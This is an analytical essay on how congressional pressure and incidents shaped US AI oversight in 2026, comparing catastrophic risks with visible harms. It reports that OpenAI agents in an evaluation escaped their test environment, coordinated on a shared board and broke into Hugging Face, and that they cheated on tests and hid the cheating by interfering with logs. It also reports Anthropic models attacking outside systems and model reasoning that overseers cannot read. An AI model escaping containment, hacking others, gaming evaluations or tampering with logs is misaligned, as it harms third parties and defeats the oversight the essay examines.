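In July OpenAI disclosed that during an internal evaluation some of its models had, without being told to, escaped from their test environment and broken into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Banks had asked in May about the possibility of this kind of event.

Outside groups raised the breach with Congress before senators opened any inquiry. On 31 July, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an immediate congressional investigation. The advocacy group's appeal fits the fire-alarm pattern, except that the company responsible for the breach was the first to report it. The five Democratic senators cited the breach three days later, but as background to their complaint about the administration.

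A second warning came on 8 September, when a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that he was resigning from Anthropic because he thought both companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Two days later Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. The same day Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, announced a bill that week to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

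According to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), OpenAI answered that it had already investigated the breach thoroughly and published a detailed report, which included how it was strengthening its security. The letters therefore cannot have prompted that report. They could still bring out information the company had not volunteered, since Hawley also asked about other incidents of models "going rogue". Neither senator asked a regulator to use its own authority, although Van Hollen asked for agencies to have access that OpenAI could refuse.

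### The hearing on AI agents

Hawley held a hearing on 30 September in the Senate homeland security subcommittee he chairs. He invited OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who declined. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks.

Three of the five witnesses study advanced AI. Chris Painter leads METR and Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which both test models for companies, and Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The other two were a law professor and an executive from Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems from hackers. None of the five came from OpenAI, Hugging Face or a federal agency, so senators could learn a lot about the problem but could not get an official to promise anything.

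Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hobbhahn wanted a law requiring outside evaluators to work inside companies while those companies develop and use models. He also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning that models produce as they work, so that people can trace what an agent did. Paul Ohm, the law professor, thought the FTC could use its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices against companies whose agents cause damage, and that ordinary lawsuits could also hold them liable. Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking offences require proof of intent, which legislators defined with human offenders in mind. Ohm recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful.

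Hawley planned a narrower bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill that he and Hawley had introduced in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models for the risk of incidents such as loss of control.

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were cautious. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, while Ashley Moody asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Democrats wanted mandatory standards. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat, said there was a growing understanding that companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

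The senators also had little first-hand experience of the systems they were discussing. *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that Senate offices could use chatbots such as ChatGPT but were not allowed to use the more advanced tools at the centre of the debate. According to FedScoop, the Senate's technology office had approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT, and offered each employee a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT.

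The limit on software agents on Senate computers leaves offices more dependent on companies and outside evaluators to explain what agents can do. An aide who has watched an agent carry out a long task can write more precise questions about access, logs and oversight than an aide who has only chatted with one. There are still sensible reasons for caution, and using an agent would not teach an aide whether it might escape from a test.

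### How the task force came about

The day before the hearing, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met AI executives at the White House. The executives signed an accord that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely and calls for "layers of controls and audits". Trump called it "morally binding". Johnson joined the president in backing a voluntary approach while senators from both parties argued for something firmer, and this disagreement within Congress lets the administration follow the position it prefers.

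On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. He chose the name because he had decided to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and he had ordered the executive branch to use the new term, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The testing centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

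Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) gives the task force's purpose as keeping America's lead and protecting Americans' interests. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations, companies and others, but the article's list does not include Congress.

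Several senators had pressed the administration shortly beforehand. On 24 September Young, an Indiana Republican, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio for formal talks between the National Security Council and AI developers, and warned of attacks on hospitals and power grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*). The task force resembles his request more than any other because it gives companies an official channel to security officials. But Trump presented it as a sequel to the accord, which was probably in preparation before Young wrote, since the White House would normally need more than five days to persuade chief executives to agree on a text and attend a meeting. Young, and Hawley at the hearing, may have made a permanent body seem more useful, but there is no public sign that either did.

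After the announcement, Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton and Kratsios on 13 October, asking them to strengthen federal standards, expand independent testing and use AI for defence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* quotes their claim that companies and researchers were examining "tens of thousands of incidents" involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The two senators and Young had signed the request for the centre's first $10 million in 2024, and Cantwell and Rounds again asked for the centre to get enough money and expertise. Cantwell had also argued at a hearing that federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models, according to the committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

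Two days later the task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) describes its other decisions in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The president's science advisers will write a report on risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity; and "model control and accountability". Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other failures. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

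The senators' letter arrived too late to shape much of this, and Stan reports no decision on their most concrete request, which was money and staff for testing. None of the task force's four leaders came from the Commerce Department, although members of both parties had spent the year asking the administration to give the department's testing centre more to do. The administration's main answer to the year's letters will therefore come in 2027, if the task force's report and the review framework become public.

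### What the incidents changed

In May, Banks could only ask what the government would do if a model acted on its own. By September, after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Hawley could name the company, the victim and the month. Some legislators were already worried. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed tests for loss of control ten months before the disclosure, although Hawley had questioned AI companies mainly about children. Congress had previously heard such concerns from researchers describing what might happen, but senators could now ask for documents about an actual incident.

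The administration's agenda changed too. In June Trump ordered tests of models' hacking skill only. In October his task force listed control of models alongside cyberattacks and biosecurity, and warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The promised reporting system addresses one of the questions Banks had asked five months earlier.

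The incidents explain that shift better than the letters do. The companies' disclosures reached officials and senators at about the same time, and the FTC had opened an investigation of the companies in the summer, before Hawley wrote to OpenAI. The Medicare breach in Australia had also shown how badly voluntary notice could work. But an issue can get onto the government's list without an incident. The task force included biosecurity, which had no comparable public case, though officials and legislators had been warning about AI-aided biological weapons for years.

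No binding rules followed in the same period. Companies could still decline the government's review, and the task force's leaders relied on their own agencies' powers, such as Ferguson's authority to investigate, to back up their warning. The incidents drew attention mainly to failures that someone had noticed and could report. Banks had thought AI that improves AI might be the most important threshold, but no company had disclosed an accident of that kind, and the task force did not include it among its report's three areas.

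## Whether this channel favours visible harms over catastrophic risks

The task force's choice of subjects fits the suspicion that letters, hearings and spending bills steer regulators towards harms that have already happened and away from larger ones that have not happened yet. The record partly supports this, since most of the letters and hearings that anyone has listed concern present harms. But present harms that their victims cannot see also get little attention, and in 2026 a few incidents moved a catastrophic risk up Congress's agenda within weeks.

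### What a harm has to pass

A harm has to meet four conditions before pressure from legislators is likely to make it an agency priority. Somebody must be hurt, realise it and complain. A legislator must gain by taking up the complaint. An agency must have legal authority over the cause. And the agency's action must have a visible result, because otherwise neither the legislator nor the agency has much reason to keep going.

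Chatbots that harm children meet all four. Parents found the conversations and told reporters, courts and senators about them. The subject appeals to both parties. In December 2025 two Republican senators, Katie Britt and James Lankford, and two Democrats, Brian Schatz and Chris Coons, wrote to eight AI companies about chatbots that had reportedly encouraged self-harm, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025). The FTC has authority over unfair and deceptive products, and companies can make changes that senators can cite as results. In April 2026 Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, began investigating how technology companies report online child sexual exploitation. MoFo notes that the committee later published the companies' answers, which described improved reporting.

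An AI-aided biological attack that has not happened fails the first condition, because it has no victims to complain. Researchers and company insiders can give warnings instead, but a legislator gains less by listening to them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to picture and see no link to their own lives. They argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and their test of messages on 1,063 people supported this. They work mainly for campaigning organisations, so they were looking for messages that move people, as a legislator would.

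The press also gives legislators less material on catastrophic risks than on visible harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of which AI risks news media cover, existential risks made up about 3.5% of the coverage and societal risks about 31%. The study predates the incidents of 2026, which have probably raised the share for existential risks.

Catastrophic risk can also be politically harder for a legislator to take up than visible harms, because it can raise the question of what China would do. A legislator can ask a toy maker about its chatbot without settling that question. At the September 2026 hearing on AI agents, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said policymakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing development could put America behind China if China did not slow down too. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which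 tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked. Liu (2026) reports both remarks in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

Warnings that meet the first two conditions have often failed the third. The senators who took up such warnings in 2023 and 2024 had no regulator to press, because none had the power to license an AI model or block its release. The fourth condition is hard to meet even for an agency with those powers, because when a safety rule prevents an attack, the result looks the same as if no attack had been coming.

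Sometimes a large danger reaches Congress through one person's story. A letter about chatbots and shootings, published by Rep. Foushee's office, says Google's Gemini sent a man on a mission that involved causing a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport and later encouraged him to kill himself. An accident there could have killed many people, but the letter mentions it as one episode in the life of a named man.

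### When the cause of the harm hides

The breach at Hugging Face was an unusual test of the first condition, because there was a victim but at first no visible culprit. Hugging Face announced an intrusion five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*. Chris Painter of METR told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests and spent days trying to hide the cheating, partly by interfering with logs.

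Someone whose systems are attacked this way may not know whom to complain about. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had reached the open internet and attacked outside systems. The company had failed to notice them for months, according to a letter published by Rep. Casar's office. The Next Web points out that no regulator caught any of them. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the September hearing, worried that companies may never report many other incidents.

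### What the counts show

The nearest thing to a measure of what Congress presses about is the law firm MoFo's count of about ten hearings and more than 20 letters on AI in the private sector in the first quarter of 2026. MoFo names six subjects:

- security risks of Chinese AI systems
- data centres
- sexualised AI images on social media
- chatbots and children
- AI's effect on jobs
- AI in children's toys

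It does not include the number of letters or hearings on each subject. Only the item on Chinese AI comes close to catastrophic risk, but a "national security risk" can be anything from stolen data to a cyberattack.

The firm gives no totals for April to June. The AI subjects it describes are pricing, data centres, scams and Chinese AI. The largest effort came from Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who asked more than two dozen companies, mostly grocery chains, about using AI to set prices. The survey omits both letters of 13 May about powerful new models, although 35 members of the House signed one of them. Those letters went to officials, whereas MoFo writes for companies' lawyers, who mainly need to know about inquiries that could reach their clients. A law firm's survey will therefore miss some of the pressure over catastrophic risk, much of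 which goes to the White House.

Nobody seems to have published a count of oversight letters by type of harm. Among the closest substitutes, American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* sorts federal bills into five categories by intent, but does not cover letters. *The AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI in the Congressional Record and found more than three times as many in the Congress that began in 2019 as in the one before, but did not separate them by type of harm. Leach's study of the six Senate hearings did not count dangers either.

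An accurate count of letters by type of harm would be hard to make because many letters never become public and others fit several categories. For example, in August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and his colleagues wrote to the House Speaker to request hearings with AI chief executives, citing both danger to Americans' safety and the possible loss of millions of jobs (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026).

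Members' private worries may also be more mixed than their letters suggest. At a House subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026, one member asked about federal staff putting sensitive data into chatbots, another about AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness, and a third about AI systems that might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces use lethal force. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, the conversation "took a turn toward the existential".

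### What state committees left out

There are firmer numbers for state governments. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyses the reports of 18 state committees that studied AI, nearly all published between 2023 and 2025. It records every risk a report mentioned, however briefly, and sorts the risks using the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue compiled from 65 documents. It then compares the share of state reports that mentioned each risk with the share of the catalogue's documents that did.

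| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 16% |

The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but its table gives 16%. Three of 18 reports would be 16.7% and two would be 11.1%, so the table's figure is probably right and represents three reports.

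The comparison favours the research documents, because the catalogue's compilers chose works that set out to classify AI's risks, while some committee reports ran to only five pages. Short reports would mention fewer risks of every kind, but that does not explain why the committees covered discrimination and fraud about as often as researchers did and weapons far less often. The division of labour in government explains part of this difference, since states do not run the armed forces, and ten of the 18 committees wanted to use AI to improve their own services. Most of the reports also came out before models had the capabilities of the best 2026 models.

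The study suggests that complaints are not the only source of the tilt towards visible harms. Study committees survey the whole subject without waiting for complaints, yet these committees also passed over catastrophic risks. The choice of outside participants does not obviously explain the omission. Industry supplied 19 of the 35 who informed New Jersey's committee, but leaders of AI companies were warning the US Senate about biological weapons at around that time.

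Environmental harm shows a different gap, because few reports mentioned it even though it is already happening. The harm is spread thinly across many people, none of whom can easily trace a higher bill or a drier river to a particular model.

### The cases side by side

The cases in earlier sections allow a rougher comparison. The last five rows of the table wholly or partly concern catastrophic risks, and the others mainly concern near-term harms.

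| Harm and body pressed | Tool | Did the pressure come first? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face scans for tax accounts (IRS, 2022) | Letters, staff briefing | No, the Treasury was already seeking alternatives | Selfie became optional; contractor stayed |
| Face scans at airports (TSA, 2023–25) | Letters | Yes | Scans expanded; an inspector general promised an audit |
| Biased hiring software (EEOC, 2018–25) | Letters | Yes, by years | Guidance from a new chair, removed in 2025 |
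| Tesla's driver assistance (NHTSA, 2025) | Letter | By eight days, with reports already on file | Investigation that included railway crossings |
| Tesla's advertising (FTC, 2021) | Letter | Yes | No case announced |
| Algorithms that cut off care (CMS, 2023–24) | Letter | After the rule, before the memo | Memo explaining the rule |
| Election deepfakes (FEC, 2023–24) | Letter | Alongside a petition | Public comments, no rule |
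| Chatbots and children (FTC, 2025) | Letters, hearing | Letters came after a commissioner's proposal; hearing came after the orders | Study of seven companies, report due in 2027 |
| Trading apps' prompts (SEC, 2023–25) | Letters and a failed rider, both against a rule | Yes | Rule delayed, then withdrawn under a new chair |
| Harmful material online (FTC, 2020–22) | Order in a spending law | Yes | Report, little change in priorities |
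| AI in British finance (FCA, 2026) | Committee report | Partly, since firms had asked too | Examples of good practice, before the deadline |
| Sexualised images from Grok (Ofcom, 2026) | Question, letters | Mostly no | Investigation, no provisional finding by October |
| False fraud accusations (Dutch government, 2017–23) | Questions, inquiry under oath | Yes | Government resigned; new unit to coordinate supervision of algorithms |
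| Discrimination by general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025) | Letter | Yes, alongside campaigners | Companies must consider it but need not always assess it |
| AI-aided weapons and cyberattacks (Senate leaders, 2024) | Framework from four senators | No, Biden's order was older | No agency acted |
| Dangerous capabilities (NIST, 2024–26) | Spending instructions | No, the institute already existed | Up to $10 million a year, no new powers |
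| Chinese models (Commerce Department, 2025) | Letter | By eleven days, with changes under way | Testing centre renamed and told to examine foreign models |
| Hacking and weapons skills of new models (White House, 2026) | Letters | No, officials were already planning | Voluntary review of hacking skill |
| Loss of control (OpenAI and the White House, 2026) | Letters, hearing | No, companies had disclosed the incidents | Task force to study model control, no binding rules |

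These cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Most were documented because legislators publicised the letter or the agency did something worth reporting, and letters that left no public record are missing. Catastrophic risk fills five of the nineteen rows because this section compares it with visible harms, but its share of all the letters Congress sends is probably much smaller.

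Even so, the table is evidence against a simple version of the suspicion. Legislators pressed agencies about biased hiring software, airport cameras and Tesla's advertising, all present concerns, and got little or nothing for years. In the American cases, agencies tended to act when they were already working on the issue or when an outcry had reached them by another route. They usually did least when legislators were clearly ahead of them. In the exceptions, the pressure was unusually strong, as Congress ordered the FTC's report by law and the Dutch inquiry brought down a government.

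The two kinds of harm differ largely in what an agency can do once it decides to act. NHTSA can order a recall and CMS can fine an insurer, while NIST's testing centre can only ask developers to cooperate. A successful letter about a car or an insurer can therefore lead to an enforceable duty, but successful letters about dangerous models have produced small budgets, voluntary tests and a task force.

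### Old laws, incidents and the president

Regulators may neglect catastrophic risk because their statutes do not cover it, and legislators may see little point in writing to an agency that cannot act. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the EU, where officials had a legal duty to address systemic risks and worked on them without waiting for someone to be harmed.

American law, however, can cover more than the table implies. As Paul Ohm told senators in September, ordinary lawsuits may already reach companies whose agents cause damage. The day before he testified, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked only for an order barring the company's agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu. The Commerce Department also used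 export controls in June to force two Anthropic models offline.

None of this law requires developers to test a model before release, and Ohm himself said a clear statute would be better than years of confusing cases. Regulators' lack of authority therefore explains much of what happens after a letter arrives. It explains less well why letters about catastrophic risk were scarce, because a member of Congress who wanted a regulator for such risks could propose a statute creating one.

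Incidents may influence congressional attention more than whether a harm is present or future. After the disclosures of July 2026, interest in loss of control rose quickly. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down and fine companies up to $20 million a day for refusing. On 3 August the House Homeland Security Committee asked OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. A week later 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, and 22 House Democrats wrote to Anthropic. The Next Web reported that there had been no hearing, subpoena or rule at that point.

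The hearing took place at the end of September. By December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three bills to create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft sponsored by a Republican and two Democrats.

The danger that AI might escape control was largely a future one both before and after July, so the incidents are the most likely reason for the change. This explanation also fits the failed efforts to address present harms. When software rejects a job applicant, for example, there is no incident that she can see.

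This account has two problems. First, the letters of May 2026 came before any company had disclosed a breach, so a demonstration of what a model could do was enough for some members. Second, an incident can mislead legislators by drawing their attention to its own details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all used the same outside testing firm, Irregular, whose test environments stayed connected to the internet. Irregular blamed a misconfiguration for the Anthropic and Meta incidents. A legislator could stop at the conclusion that companies need better-sealed test environments. Some looked further, and one of the 23 questions asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails before it pursued AI that improves itself, a subject on which no accident had occurred.

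Smaller precursors can also be easy to miss. At the September hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system pointed the attacker towards the network that runs the plant and tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A utility that keeps the water running has little reason to complain, so legislators hear of near misses like this mainly when a security company chooses to mention them.

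The remaining explanation is that the White House decides what agencies work on, whatever Congress wants. When Donald Trump prepared an order against state AI laws in December 2025, Everett (2025) read it in *AI regulation delays plague Congress* as a message that Trump would make policy if Congress would not. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) describe the administration's steps on frontier models in June 2026 as an "unprecedented expansion of federal oversight". Semafor called that month's executive order unexpected and quoted Senator Mike Rounds, who had been working on AI legislation, as saying, "Give me a few days back here to put everything together again."

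In September, Congress still had not reached consensus and Trump opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Yet Hashim and colleagues report that by early December Trump's task force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month.

Presidents have more influence over agencies than congressional letters do, but this is true for visible harms as well as catastrophic risks. The White House approved the FTC's study of chatbots and children, and the EEOC's work on hiring software began and ended with changes of president. If presidents decide in both areas, their power cannot by itself explain why Congress presses more about visible harms. Biden and Trump both ordered work on dangerous capabilities before any disaster, which suggests that the tilt toward visible harms belongs more to Congress's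 letters, hearings and spending bills than to the federal government as a whole. Presidential orders are weaker protection than a statute, however, because a later president can revoke them, as Trump did with Biden's.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics fear the opposite, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is hurting now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*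 so that they differed in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. Reading about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, those who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

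The experiments are good evidence about individuals but weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about two things at once without worrying less about either, while a committee has limited hearing time and an agency has a fixed number of lawyers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the results leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms.

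The critics' argument also has weaknesses, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) identifies step by step. One version holds that talk of existential risk produces hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and that its rapid growth then made people worry about existential risk. However, the paper grants that technology executives who resist regulation could distract from present harms.

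Earlier sections give examples of catastrophic risks crowding out visible harms and of the reverse. Drafters of the EU's code of practice removed discrimination from the list of risks that companies must always assess but kept weapons and loss of control. In Britain, the scandal over Grok's images took up ministers' time while a promised bill on the most powerful models waited. Each example has other possible causes, such as the wording of the EU law and the British government's earlier hesitation. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk reduce worry about present harms, not whether a legislator who spends the year on chatbots neglects biological weapons as a result.

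### Is the tilt a fault?

Many people think regulators should deal with present harms first. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". People whom a program has wrongly accused of fraud or refused care have a claim that hypothetical victims do not yet have. Their cases also come with evidence a court will accept, so a regulator that starts with them is less likely to waste money. A British House of Lords committee took a similar view, finding fears of existential risk exaggerated, though it thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which describes the Lords' position, adds that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk can leave them ignorant of actual suffering elsewhere.

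In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price replies to the *Nature* editorial by asking why people should not care about both present harms and extinction risk. His main point is a principle of ordinary risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before it can safely be ignored. Critics who call extinction speculative have shown that it is uncertain, but they would need to show that it is extremely unlikely. Someone who dies in an attack five years from now will also have had as much right to protection as someone harmed today, although no one can be as sure that the future attack will happen.

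The argument from evidence is partly circular. Regulators have good evidence about harms that victims can see and report, so the priorities of a system that relies on complaints will always appear well supported. When senators asked the EEOC in 2020, it had never received a charge about hiring software, but that told them very little about how often the software discriminated.

People who think the tilt towards visible harms is a fault worry mainly about an unprecedented disaster that comes without warning. Learning from accidents works for cars because each crash is small compared with the number of cars, but it fails if the first accident is the catastrophe. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the incidents of 2026 "our warning shots" and told senators that "next time, we may not be so lucky".

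Hobbhahn also described how a warning might fail to arrive. Companies currently check what an agent is doing partly by reading the reasoning it writes out. When Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in ways people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that was not entirely English and that they could not fully understand, and they had no reliable way round the problem.

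Sceptics can answer that alarms about the future are often false, and that a legislator has few means of telling a good forecast from a bad one. RAND's first report on chatbots and biological attacks, for example, was more alarming than the results of its finished experiment. A regulator that acted on every such warning would impose costs on companies and their customers to prevent some disasters that were never going to happen. Sceptics can also answer that smaller incidents may give warning of large disasters, as the breach at Hugging Face arguably did, but this depends on luck and on companies disclosing what went wrong. The point about false alarms is stronger, but it is a reason to pay for better tests before deciding, since RAND got its less alarming results by running an experiment.

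Some work on present harms may also reduce catastrophic risks, so the two priorities need not always compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does today can make other existential risks worse.

Routine inspection would help with both. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and the testing centre could limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills but note that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. An agency with similar powers over employers' software could find discrimination that applicants never learn about, which is close to what the senators asked the EEOC for in 2020. The old objection that police patrols are expensive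 still applies, and for 2026 Congress allowed the testing centre no more than $10 million.
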